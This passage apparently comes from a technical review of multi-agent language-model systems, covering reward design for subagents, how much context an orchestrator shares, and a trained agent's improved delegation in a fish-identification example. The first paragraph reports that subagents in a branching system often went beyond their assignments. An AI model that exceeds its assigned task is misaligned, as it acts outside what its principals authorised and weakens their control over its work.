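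Withholding the task reward therefore does less to keep a subagent on its assignment than it does for a robot that observes only its own body. In the branching system, agents often went beyond their assignments before the reinforcement learning described above. Each branch starts with the same text as the main thread, so its context includes the original question as well as its assignment. The model may have been following its interpretation of the user's aim, or it may have misunderstood where the subtask ended.

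Designers can hide more information by starting each subagent with a separate prompt. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) uses agents to write computer-checkable mathematics. Each subagent sees only its instructions, notes and files, not the orchestrator's conversation. This is close to information hiding in the feudal design, except that the orchestrator decides how much to reveal each time it writes an instruction.

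Hiding too much can make the subagent's work worse. Hong and colleagues describe a user who asked where a fish popularised by *Finding Nemo* had been found outside its native range before 2020. The user also mentioned researching pets that became invasive after their owners released them. Before training, the main agent left that detail out of its request to the subagent, and the team gave the wrong postcode. After training, it included the detail and the team answered correctly. Its new request contained most of the original question, so the subagent could have worked out the overall aim from it. One example cannot show how often missing detail leads to a wrong answer.

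Prior knowledge also weakens one of the arguments for withholding the task reward. An untrained worker in a maze needs a goal reward to learn anything before the team first succeeds. A language model can already search, write code and follow many instructions, which is why teams with frozen subagents can work. It therefore doesn't need a subtask reward to become competent at the basics, though one can still help it learn faster, as happened in TextCraft-Synth.

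When one model plays every role, the task reward also reaches the subagents indirectly. In RAO, a subagent may earn reward only for its subtask, but the same model learns from the overall outcome when it acts as the top agent, and what it learns there can affect how it behaves as a subagent. Hong and colleagues train separate models for the main agent and the subagent, so in their system a designer could keep the task reward out of the subagent's training by setting the outcome weight to zero.
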